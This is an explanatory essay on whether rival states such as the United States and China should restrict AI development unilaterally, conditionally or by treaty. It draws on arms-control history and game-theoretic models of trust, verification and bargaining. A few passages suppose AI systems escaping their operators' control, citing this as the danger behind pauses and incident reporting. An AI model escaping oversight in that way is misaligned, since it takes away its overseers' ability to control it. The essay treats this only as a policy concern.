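# Moving First on AI Safety Restrictions: Unilateral Steps and Reciprocal Commitments Between Rival States

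## The question and the basic games

In arms control, a unilateral initiative is a restriction that a state adopts before its rival has agreed to anything in return. The state usually hopes for a reciprocal commitment, a restriction the rival adopts in response or in exchange. American scholars developed the idea around 1960 for nuclear weapons. It has returned in writing on artificial intelligence because governments face a similar problem. A government may believe that the most capable AI systems are dangerous, even that their makers could lose control of them. It may be willing to limit its own companies but fear that a rival would use the time to catch up or pull ahead. It would accept limits if the rival did, but it does not know whether the rival would. It can restrict itself first and hope the rival follows, offer to restrict itself if the rival does, or carry on and wait for a treaty.

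Discussions of this question usually focus on the United States and China because they lead in AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, places the European Union behind them and Russia further back. A limit kept by both countries would therefore cover most of the world's leading systems, but a country that kept it alone would help the competitor it most fears. The first mover, the state that restricts itself first, need not be either of them. McNamara thinks the EU is most likely to go first, partly because it cares less about military advantage and partly because a laggard gains when everyone slows down.

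### Where the idea comes from

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, was an early advocate of moving first. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) records his argument to Tocsin, a Harvard disarmament group, that every Cold War move provoked a matching military reaction, so the habit of reacting that drove the build-up might also drive a reduction. His 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, turned this into a plan for a series of small announced concessions, which he named GRIT. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, each step was to be small and reversible enough to leave American security intact. The plan was therefore very different from unilateral disarmament, though critics could easily confuse the two.

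Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, arrived at a similar practice from nearly the opposite premise. Osgood saw distrust as the obstacle and wanted to reduce it, whereas Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, held that the superpowers' common interest in avoiding war "does not depend on trust and good faith". Each could abstain from something simply because it expected the other to abstain for as long as it did so itself. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin included unilateral initiatives and tacit understandings alongside negotiated agreements. Their aims, as listed in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), were to avoid a war neither side wanted, to cut the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war came anyway.

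### Four sequences

"Moving first" covers several different acts, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. The most useful guide is *Arms Control without Treaties* (1998), by Bunn, a former American arms-control negotiator, and Holloway, a historian of the Cold War.

An unconditional step binds the state that takes it whether or not its rival reciprocates. Mikhail Gorbachev took one in December 1988, when he announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut about half a million troops. He hoped that other countries would follow, but he did not make the cut depend on it. The AI equivalent would be a law that forbids some class of AI development regardless of what other countries do.

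A unilateral step that lapses unless the rival matches it contains a conditional offer. When Nikita Khrushchev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in March 1958, he reserved the freedom to resume if the other nuclear powers did not do the same. Schelling had that moratorium in mind when he described a proposal made through action, which "continues if matched by corresponding action on the other side". The first mover is exposed only until the deadline. But the rival has to understand what would count as a match, and Schelling warned that this understanding matters far more in informal bargaining than in a treaty, because there is no written text to fall back on.

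In a simultaneous exchange, both sides act together, so neither has to go first, though each government still has to believe that the other will carry out its half. Bunn and Holloway give the example of an offer to take 100 warheads off missiles if the other side will do the same or its equivalent. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union made such an exchange when they issued identical declarations supporting a UN resolution against placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

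A negotiated treaty puts the exchange in writing, makes it legally binding and usually provides for verification, which is how one state checks that another is keeping a restriction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did this for the declarations of 1963. Treaties are slow, however. The Russian parliament received START II, an agreement to reduce strategic nuclear arms, in June 1995 and had not approved it when Bunn and Holloway wrote in February 1998. The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI at a summit in November 2023, but the two countries have no treaty limiting it.

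Actual diplomacy mixes these. Bunn and Holloway found that in most cases where cooperation followed, the two sides had talked before either took the step it hoped the other would reciprocate. A government that "moves first" has often sounded out the other side beforehand.

### What a state might restrict first

The restriction most often discussed is a pause or cap on large training runs, the long computations by which developers build new AI models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way this might happen. In its scenario, AI systems take over much of AI research in the late 2020s, the American and Chinese governments each gather their companies into a national project, and an accident frightens both governments. They then agree to restrict the size of new training runs, which could mean anything from a mild slowdown to a complete stop.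 Of the restrictions listed, this one would set back a state acting alone the most. Its companies could restart within days of a reversal, but they could not recover the months in which the rival kept training. The restriction also requires intrusive monitoring, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats whether states would accept such monitoring under a moratorium as a key issue.

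Schelling argued in his essay that an outright halt to nuclear tests would outlast a selective one, because two sides that are not negotiating can converge on "none" far more easily than on a particular yield or altitude. If the same holds for AI, a cap requires less sacrifice than a full pause but is harder to match without talks, since the rival must settle on the same threshold and the same way of measuring it.

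A state gives up less by requiring testing before release. Testing delays a product, but the developer can train the next model in the meantime, so a rival that ignores the example gains little beyond some market share. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was a partial step towards such a requirement. McNamara describes it as the first legally binding American safety regulation for AI, under which companies would undergo safety assessments overseen by federal agencies. A testing requirement is also easy to undo, as Donald Trump showed when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

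Most states would give up even less by keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control. A president could declare that no AI system will ever decide to launch a nuclear weapon and order the armed forces to build their command systems accordingly. Commercial AI would be unaffected, and the state would lose only whatever speed automation might have added to a retaliatory strike. But a later government could reverse the order inside a classified system, and no outsider would see it happen.

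Incident reporting is only partly reversible. Suppose a government required developers to notify a public office within days whenever an AI system escaped its operators' control, and passed summaries to the rival. The government could end the practice at any time, but it could not take back what it had already disclosed, including weaknesses that the rival might exploit.

For a first mover, the important difference among these measures is how badly off it would be if the rival did nothing. Jervis (1978) made this vulnerability central in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the classic article on how states frighten one another by arming for their own safety. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does, while a fragile one has to assume the worst. In Jervis's example, the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed the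 country could absorb a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would all but guarantee catastrophe. A government's view of a pause in AI training likewise depends on whether it thinks it could absorb a rival's lead.

### The two games

Game theory reduces the problem to a choice between restraint and racing, made by each of two states without seeing what the other has chosen. How a state ranks the four possible outcomes depends on its type. A benign state prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a restrained rival. A hostile state prefers to exploit. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, put numbers on these rankings for a laboratory test of a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd:

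| Outcome | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 2 | 1 |
| It races while the rival restrains itself | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It restrains itself while the rival races | −1 | −1 |

The units are arbitrary. The two types suffer equally from being exploited and differ only in whether they would enjoy exploiting someone else.

Two hostile states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 2 from racing and 1 from restraint. If its rival races, it gets 0 from racing and −1 from restraint. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 0, although both would prefer the 1 they would get from mutual restraint.

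Two benign states are in a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each desert to chase a rabbit. Each state's best choice depends on what the other does. If the rival restrains itself, a state gets 2 from restraint and 1 from racing. If the rival races, it gets −1 from restraint and 0 from racing. Mutual restraint is stable once both states expect it. So is mutual racing, which is worse for both and persists only because each fears the other will race.

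A hostile state races whatever its rival does, so a benign state facing one does best to race too. But the benign state cannot tell which kind of rival it has. Kydd defines trust as the probability, *t*, that a state assigns to its rival being benign. Suppose that a benign rival would restrain itself and a hostile one would race. Restraint is then worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, on average, and racing is worth *t*, so restraint is the better choice only if *t* exceeds one half. The threshold is higher when being exploited is worse. If the payoff from being exploited were −4 instead of −1, *t* would have to exceed four fifths. A government could thus sensibly make a pledge about nuclear launch to a rival with which it would never agree to pause training.

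### Why the argument is about which game it is

If one state openly restricts itself first, a benign rival gets 2 by matching the restriction and 1 by racing ahead, so it matches. A hostile rival gets 1 by matching and 2 by racing, so it races. The first mover therefore gets 2 if its rival is benign and −1 if its rival is hostile. People who agree on every detail of a proposed pause can still disagree about whether it is wise, because they assume different kinds of rival.

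Writers on AI disagree about which game applies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In its scenario on autonomous weapons, the best outcome for either country is to accelerate while the other keeps to a limit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, as a stag hunt. Its payoff table gives each side 5 if neither races, 3 to a side that races alone and 0 to the side left behind. Winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint because, on this account, racing makes catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe would harm the winner too. A reader who thinks the danger remote, or the prize enormous, will value winning alone above mutual restraint, which makes the game a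 prisoner's dilemma.

A rival would race in either game, so its racing does not show which one is being played. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how governments may come to see AI as winner-take-all, with utter strategic subordination for whoever comes second. That belief could make a state hostile by raising the value of winning, or leave it benign but terrified of losing. The paper also cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection that the United States and China are not yet in a real race, and that private American firms have used talk of one to attract resources and argue for lighter regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such talk leads governments to delay or weaken actual constraints, even as every major player endorses responsible AI.

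Officials can also fail to consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Its author weighed three cases (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build) but not the case in which neither builds, and he recommended building.

Osgood's plan makes most sense if the rival is afraid but has benign intentions, since small concessions can then correct a misperception. Schelling's conditional restraint does not require a benign rival, but it does require both states to expect to keep dealing with each other. Jervis notes that defecting is the only rational response in a prisoner's dilemma played once, whereas indefinite repetition gives even hostile players a reason to hold back. Nuclear testing offered that kind of repetition, because a state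 could answer a rival's test with its own. Whether AI does too depends on whether a temporary lead can become permanent, and nobody knows if it can.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The objection has force here because the tables allow no partial restraint and give both states the same stakes, even though a front-runner and a laggard have different ones. The tables also assume that each government chooses without knowing the other's choice, whereas a government that announces a restriction lets its rival see it before deciding.

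## When the order of moves changes the outcome

A benign state needs less trust (*t*) to justify restraint when it moves first and its rival can see whether it has restricted itself. When both states choose at once, restraint is worth 3*t* − 1 on average and racing is worth *t*, so the state should restrain itself only if *t* is at least one half. Racing has value in that case only because a benign rival might hold back, unaware that the state is racing. When the state moves first, restraint is still worth 3*t* − 1, but racing is worth 0 because the rival will see it and race too. The threshold therefore falls to one third.

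A government with trust of 0.4 in its rival would race if it had to choose without seeing the rival's move. A benign rival with the same doubts would also race, and both would get 0. If the government restricts first, its expected payoff is 0.2. Going first still helps if the victim of exploitation loses 4 instead of 1, because it lowers the trust needed to justify restraint from four fifths to two thirds.

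Even a state whose trust is above one half can gain by moving first, because two benign states can otherwise get stuck racing each other. Once one has visibly stopped, the other does best to stop too, and it needs no trust because the first has already stopped.

A state that knows its rival is hostile does worse by moving first on restrictions in a single round, getting −1 instead of the 0 it would get by racing.

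These results hold only if the rival can see the restriction and it lasts long enough for the rival to respond. If a government could secretly reverse its pledge to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, each state would still have to choose without knowing the other's choice, no matter which announced first. Moving first also doesn't prove that a state is benign. With hostile payoffs, moving first is worth 2*t* − 1 and racing openly is worth 0, so a hostile state that thinks its rival is probably benign would also move first.

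A benign state would still rather go second. If it can rely on a benign rival to start, waiting is worth 2*t*, which is 1 − *t* more than the 3*t* − 1 it would get from moving first. Two governments can therefore both see the merit of a first step and each leave it to the other.

### Repeating the game

Two hostile states always race in a single round, but over repeated rounds they can punish each other. Suppose both have agreed to restrain themselves, and each will race forever if it catches the other cheating. How well this threat works depends on the discount factor, *d*, the weight a government gives to a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. The factor is lower if the government is impatient or if the contest may end before the next round.

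A hostile state that restrains itself permanently receives 1 per round, worth 1/(1 − *d*) in total, where *d* is the discount factor. If it cheats, it receives 2 per round for the *k* rounds before its rival detects the cheating and 0 afterwards, worth 2(1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good if *d*^*k* ≥ 1/2, so *d* must be at least 0.50 if detection takes one round, 0.71 if it takes two and 0.84 if it takes four.

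*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) derives a more general version of this condition, which also covers unequal deals and harmful races. A lopsided deal is harder to enforce because the state with the worse share has less to lose by reneging. If mutual restraint were worth only 0.5 a round to one of the hostile states, *d*^*k* would have to reach 0.75, which means a discount factor of 0.93 when detection takes four rounds. A cap on AI training could easily be lopsided, since it would stop the leading state's largest projects while leaving the state behind it room to grow. States have more reason to keep a deal when the alternative is worse. If mutual racing gave each state a payoff of −0.5 a round instead of zero, *d*^*k* would need to be only 0.4. Governments that think the race itself is dangerous can therefore tolerate slower detection.

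Permanent retaliation also requires that a state can recognise cheating. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to vary their actions in fixed proportions but can observe only the actions themselves, so an odd run might be cheating or chance. Threats to retaliate against any deviation fail in this setting. The paper shows that sufficiently patient players can still cooperate if each runs a statistical test on the other's record and punishes only if the record fails. A government watching a rival's data centres would face similar doubts. Gathering enough evidence to be confident takes time, and a longer delay raises *k*.

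A more serious problem arises if cheating changes the balance of power. Fearon points out that tit-for-tat, or answering each move in kind, can fail when current dealings affect future bargaining strength, because the victim may no longer be able to retaliate effectively. A state loses little by responding late to a nuclear test, but if it responds a year late to a secret AI programme, the rival's AI systems may already be doing much of the rival's research.

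### The cost of waiting for an answer

The condition for deterring cheats applies once both states are holding back. Before that, the first mover holds back alone. Suppose it loses 1 a round while it waits, and withdraws if its rival hasn't reciprocated after *k* rounds. The present value of its loss from waiting is (1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*). If the rival does reciprocate after *k* rounds, the first mover gains 1 a round from then on, which has a present value of *d*^*k*/(1 − *d*). Moving first is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the rival reciprocates exceeds (1 − *d*^*k*)/*d*^*k*.

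| Rounds before detection or reply (*k*) | Lowest discount factor that deters cheating | Chance of a reply a first mover needs when *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 52% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 88% |
| 7 | 0.91 | more than 100% |

A reply after seven rounds would come too late to justify the wait, even if it were certain. A benign first mover, which values mutual restraint at 2 a round, needs only half these probabilities, about 6% for a reply after one round and 26% after four. It can also wait longer, but even a certain reply would come too late for it after eleven rounds or more.

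How many rounds a reply takes depends partly on the technology. Suppose a rival government needs a year to debate and adopt a matching restriction. A first mover with hostile payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9 needs an 11% chance of success if that year covers one generation of AI systems, and a 52% chance if it covers four. This comparison assumes that each generation carries the same risk of ending the contest, for instance by giving one side a permanent lead. Ordinary political impatience depends on calendar time, so faster technology alone would not increase it.

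The formula also makes the first mover's position look better than it is, because it assumes that a state can withdraw and return to an even race. In practice, the state would restart from behind or with a smaller lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long a front-runner can stop before it loses its lead. In his example, which takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the follower starts six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. A follower that had kept pace through its own research alone would need only six months. Even 12 months is short for diplomacy. The Russian parliament took more than twice that long to approve START II.

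Slowing down gives a leader more time than stopping does. In Gan's model, the follower cannot overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In his main example, the leader can do this by devoting less than 1% of its computing capacity to making its models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed, but at 0.5% the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. These figures depend on the follower mostly imitating the leader. If the follower were more self-sufficient, the leader could slow down much less without being overtaken.

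Gan also finds that an agreement becomes harder to sustain over time, even when both states are keeping it. Chips and data centres accumulate during a pause, so a state that starts cheating later can move faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap between the states has not changed. With Gan's chosen payoffs and monitoring costs, both states would keep paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating only until about month 19. They would continue until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, and would never start if it cost twice as much.

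The dates are illustrative because Gan chose the national payoffs without evidence. They also depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In his main example, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the idle leader, then slows because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 40, so the follower would have gained nothing by cheating if only reaching that milestone first mattered.

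### Conditional offers

A state can avoid waiting alone by making its restriction depend on the rival's. In the single-round game, making this offer is better than moving first if the deal is perfectly enforceable. A benign rival accepts because mutual restraint is its favourite outcome. A hostile rival also accepts, because it can no longer race against a restrained opponent and must choose between 1 from mutual restraint and 0 from mutual racing. The state making the offer therefore gets 2 whatever its rival's type. But if a hostile rival can accept and then cheat without detection, the state gets 2 with probability *t* and −1 otherwise. Its expected payoff is then 3*t* − 1, the same as from moving first, so a rival's promise that it can't verify gives it no protection.

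*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces conditional commitments to an article on bargaining that Schelling published in 1956, and credits Nigel Howard with first studying them in the prisoner's dilemma in 1971. Later theorists had players submit computer programs that choose an action after inspecting the other player's program. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that mutual cooperation becomes stable in a prisoner's dilemma if each player commits to cooperate on condition that the other does too. But the players have to reveal their commitments to each other, which the paper warns may be impractical. Two governments would have to disclose the conditions under which they would start and stop restraining their AI programmes.

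The simplest version is a matching pledge, in which a government promises to cap training runs at a given size once its rival does the same. The government gives up nothing until then. It can also act at once but set an expiry date, as Khrushchev in effect did with his test moratorium, which limits the loss if the rival doesn't respond. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state loses 3.4 if its restriction lapses unanswered after four rounds, compared with 10 if it keeps the restriction forever without an answer. A shorter deadline limits the loss further but may expire before the rival's officials have agreed among themselves what to do.

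Treaties can work in a similar way, taking effect only when enough states, or particular states, have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify it before it takes effect. No party has to give up testing under the treaty while an important rival stays outside, but any one of the 44 can block it. The United States and China have not ratified it, and it is still not in force.

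States can get much the same result without signing anything. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of American states whose laws award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Each law is unilateral, but together they can work as an agreement. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general mechanism for climate policy. Each country passes a law stating how much it will do for each level of effort by the others. A fixed rule then finds the largest set of contributions that satisfies every country's conditions, and those contributions become binding.

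In their example, country A offers one gigatonne of carbon cuts a year for every two gigatonnes cut worldwide, up to a maximum of ten. Countries B, C and D each offer eight if the world total reaches 30. The four offers add up to 34, which meets everyone's conditions, so all four countries are bound at once. The rule has to select the largest set because countries could usually also keep their conditional promises by all cutting nothing. The same rule would work for two AI powers. An American law and a Chinese regulation could each impose a cap from the day the other contained an equivalent one, so neither country would have to go first.

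The theory behind the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for it. Heitzig and colleagues tested it with learning algorithms in a simple simulated economy. The simulated countries did significantly better than without negotiation, but they did not settle on the outcome the theory predicts. The simulation also assumed that every country kept its commitments. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that real countries might cheat or reject offers that would benefit them. They also identify a drawback for unconditional first movers, which have less to offer when bargaining begins. A government that has already paused its largest training runs cannot offer that pause in exchange for a rival's.

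### Where conditional offers stall

A conditional offer may achieve little because it carries little risk for the state that makes it, which can leave the offer open for years without a reply and suffer almost no harm. Such an offer may also do less than an unconditional step to change opinion abroad. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions, in which only unconditional pledges by other governments raised public support for more ambitious climate policy. The public may respond differently to restrictions on AI, where a rival's gain is more threatening. Still, a government that wants to strengthen the advocates of restraint in a rival country should not assume that a conditional offer will work as well as an unconditional step.

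Even governments willing to match each other's restrictions can disagree about what counts as a match. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries may make their climate pledges conditional on what others do. Heitzig and colleagues note that very few have, and that most of those conditions are too vague or too hard to compare to have much effect. Similar disputes could arise over AI. A front-runner might propose that neither country train a model larger than the front-runner's current largest, which would let the laggard catch up but not overtake it. The laggard might prefer equal percentage cuts in computing capacity, or might want the front-runner to lift its export controls on chips first.

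States have to agree on a deal before they can cheat on it, and there are usually several deals that both would prefer to none. Fearon argues that political scientists had neglected disputes over which deal to choose and had treated arms control as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the difficulty was to stop cheating. In his model, two states have two possible deals, one better for each side, and each holds out hoping the other will give in. Until one does, both are worse off than they would be under either deal.

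A long future makes a deal easier to enforce but slower to reach. Enforcement is easier because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. Bargaining is slower because a state will enjoy the better deal's terms for longer, and another month of delay matters less. Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the average wait is one year, and the states settle within that year about 63% of the time. His formula implies that halving the discount rate to 5% would double the average wait to two years. As the discount rate approaches zero, the average wait grows without limit.

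This result comes from a model with only two possible deals. Fearon concedes that when states can choose among many compromises, bargaining theory does not clearly predict whether long standoffs will occur. He also explains why studies of past negotiations tend to understate the fear of cheating. Governments rarely negotiate seriously over a deal they think nobody could enforce, so the cases scholars collect are mostly ones where cheating already looked manageable.

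Fearon's main historical example is the nuclear arms race of the 1950s. In a June 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He concluded that the United States should not give up this bargaining advantage for little in return. Fearon takes the memo as evidence that Dulles would have accepted an end to the race on good enough terms and expected better ones later. Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, had concluded that most American officials preferred an unconstrained race to any conceivable agreement. One memo is not enough to show which view is right, and either motive would have led officials to reject Soviet proposals. The difference matters to a first mover because a generous offer may persuade a rival that is holding out for better terms but will not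 persuade one that prefers racing. A government that expects its lead in AI chips to widen would have the same reason to hold out as Dulles did.

Deadlines can break a standoff if the negotiators cannot move them. Fearon found that in the GATT trade talks, deadlines the negotiators set themselves did little to produce serious offers. In the Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American president's negotiating authority from Congress expired. Negotiators in the later Uruguay Round let even deadlines of that kind pass, and Congress had granted an extension. An expiry date on a unilateral AI restriction therefore creates little pressure if the government that set it can extend it simply by making an announcement.

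States can also reduce delay by making agreements shorter. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested Fearon's argument on a random sample of international agreements. Those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. Some of the difference may arise because states choose short terms for easier subjects. Still, a one-year mutual pause on large training runs would give each government less reason to fight over the exact cap, and it would end before Gan's monitoring problem became acute. But if both governments expected the first year's terms to become the starting point for every renewal, they would bargain over those terms as if they were permanent, and the gain in speed would disappear.

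## How a first step can reveal a state's intentions

Hostile states may also move first, so a rival needs some way to tell them from benign ones. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd concluded that benign states can reassure each other if they are more willing than hostile ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He expanded the argument in a 2005 book.

### Two rounds with different stakes

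In Kydd's model, two states choose twice between restraint and racing. Each knows its own type and starts with trust *t* in the other. They make their first choices at the same time, see what the other did, revise their trust and choose again. The first-round payoffs equal the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, so if α is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second. With AI, the first choice might be whether to report serious incidents to the rival, and the second whether to cap training runs.

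The second round is the single-round game with the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used. A hostile state races, and a benign state restrains itself only if its revised trust is at least one half. A hostile state therefore has a reason to restrain itself in the first round, since it may win a benign rival's trust and exploit it in the second, when more is at stake. What early restraint reveals depends on how many hostile states find this worthwhile. The model has four equilibria, or patterns of behaviour from which neither state would gain by departing alone.

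When trust is at least one half and the early stakes are low, both benign and hostile states restrain themselves in the first round, so an observer learns nothing from their restraint. Benign states then cooperate in the second round because they already trusted each other enough, and a hostile state exploits its rival. A long record of kept promises on minor matters could hide this situation.

When trust is below one half and the early stakes are high, benign and hostile states both race in each of the two rounds. The benign state races out of fear, so an observer again cannot tell the two types apart.

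When trust and early stakes are low, benign states restrain themselves and hostile ones sometimes do too, so restraint is partial evidence of good intentions. Suppose trust is one third and the first round matters half as much as the second. A hostile state then restrains itself a quarter of the time, so seeing restraint raises a rival's trust from one third to two thirds. Benign states that have both shown restraint continue it three quarters of the time.

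When the stakes fall between these cases, benign states restrain themselves in the first round and hostile ones race. Each state's first move therefore proves whether it is benign or hostile, so two benign states can cooperate in the second round without fear.

Racing in both rounds is also an equilibrium at every level of trust and stakes. Kydd sets it aside, arguing that states that trust each other enough are unlikely to settle on the worse outcome. In his model, therefore, benign states can reassure each other but will not necessarily do so.

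### How large the step must be

Whether restraint fully reveals a state's type depends on what each type would gain by imitating the other. A hostile state that races in the first round expects 2α*t*, and nothing in the second because its rival now knows its type. If it restrains itself, it expects α(2*t* − 1) in the first round and 2*t* in the second, when it exploits any benign rival it has deceived. Early restraint therefore lowers its first-round payoff by α and raises its second-round payoff by 2*t*, so it will race from the start only if α is at least 2*t*.

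If a benign state restrains itself, it expects a payoff of α(3*t* − 1) in the first round and 2*t* in the second, where α is the size of the first step and *t* is the state's trust in its rival. If it races, it expects α*t* in the first round and nothing in the second, because its rival concludes that it is hostile. Restraint is at least as good as racing if α(1 − 2*t*) is no more than 2*t*. This holds for a step of any size when trust is at least one half. When trust is lower, the step can be no larger than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

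| Trust in the rival (*t*) | Smallest step that hostile states will not copy (α) | Largest step that benign states will risk (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | No limit |

When rival states deeply distrust each other, the first step has to be small. A benign state will not risk a large one, and a small one is enough to deter a hostile state from taking it, because the hostile state doubts that it will find a benign rival to exploit later. But a smaller step also leaves less room for error. When trust is one third, the largest workable step is three times the smallest, but when trust is one tenth, it is only a quarter larger. A government aiming for the middle of this narrower range would miss it if it misjudged the importance of its step by 15%.

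Fear of the consequences of being exploited has a similar effect to distrust. If a state loses 4 instead of 1 when its rival exploits it, the range at a trust of one third falls from 0.67–2.00 to 0.22–0.29. A government that thinks a rival could use a lead in AI to ruin it must therefore start with a small step and judge its size precisely, even if it thinks the rival may well be benign.

When rival states are on fairly good terms, a small first step reveals very little about their intentions, because a hostile state would take it too. At a trust level of 0.8, the first step must matter at least 1.6 times as much as what follows to keep a hostile state from copying it.

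Governments would have to estimate α, and Washington and Beijing could easily disagree about its value. A pledge to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions might matter a tenth as much as a cap on training runs, or half as much. The players in Kydd's model know the stakes and each other's possible payoffs, and they calculate correctly. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory, students who played the game cooperated much less often than the model predicts.

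### When one state goes first

Kydd's players choose simultaneously, whereas a unilateral initiative lets the rival see the step before responding. This changes what a hostile state gives up by showing restraint. Suppose one state makes its first-round choice, the other sees it and responds, and both then play the second round simultaneously as before.

A hostile first mover can no longer exploit a benign rival by racing in the first round, because the rival will see it and race too. If it restrains itself, it loses an average of only α(1 − 2*t*), assuming a hostile rival would exploit it immediately. It will therefore imitate a benign state unless the step size α is at least 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), which was previously the largest step a benign state would risk. Once trust reaches one half, it will imitate a step of any size. A benign first mover will now risk a larger step than before, up to 2*t*/(1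 − 3*t*), with no limit once trust reaches one third.

The reply is also hard to interpret. Once the first mover has shown itself to be benign, a hostile rival can race immediately and get 2α, or match the step for α and exploit the first mover's trust later for another 2. It races immediately only if α is at least 2, meaning the opening exchange matters at least twice as much as everything after it. One step and one reply can therefore reveal both states with certainty only if α is that high and trust is between one quarter and one half. If trust is one third, a simultaneous exchange can do the same when α is only 0.67.

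When one state goes first, restraint is easier to justify in a single round but reveals less about intentions. If a state makes a small concession and its rival makes one in return, the first state has some evidence about its rival's intentions, but a patient hostile state would have responded the same way. Governments that mainly want to learn about each other would do better to decide separately and announce their decisions at the same time.

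The rival may also misread the first step. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) distinguish mistrust (uncertainty about a rival's preferences) from misperception (an error in observing what the rival did). If there is a 25% chance that the rival mistakes restraint for racing, the trust that a benign first mover needs in a single round rises from about 0.33 to 0.44. A pause in AI training is easy to misread in this way because a company that has stopped a training run can look much like one that has moved it to a secret site.

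Acemoglu and Wolitzky add a third problem, misunderstanding, which arises when a state does not know what its rival thinks it saw. Their example is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the House, which most Americans thought consistent with the status quo and China treated as a significant escalation. When the game repeats and both sides know about a misperception, they eventually return to cooperation. A private misperception can trap them in permanent conflict, because one side retaliates for an offence that the other does not know it appeared to commit. Kydd concluded from his single-round model that benign states would account for only a small proportion of conflicts, especially as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that over repeated rounds such conflicts can be fairly common even when misperceptions are very rare. A first mover therefore has good reason to ask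 its rival what it observed before treating silence as a refusal.

### Four kinds of cost

Kydd's model does not specify why early restraint would hurt a hostile state. In 1997, James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a threat believable. It can tie its hands, so that backing down later would hurt it, or it can sink costs by spending something now that it cannot recover. Kai Quek added installment costs and reducible costs in 2021. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies all four to the question of how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is harder than making a limit on development believable, because the United States would keep acquiring the capability it promised not to abuse.

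A president ties the country's hands by publicly promising to use advanced AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty. The country loses nothing unless it breaks the promise, which would damage its reputation. If the damage exceeded 1 in the units above, a hostile state would do better from mutual restraint than from exploiting its rival, and would behave like a benign one. But if AI raised the gain from exploitation from 2 to 20, the damage would have to exceed 19. Patell and Guest doubt that reputational damage could be that large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful.

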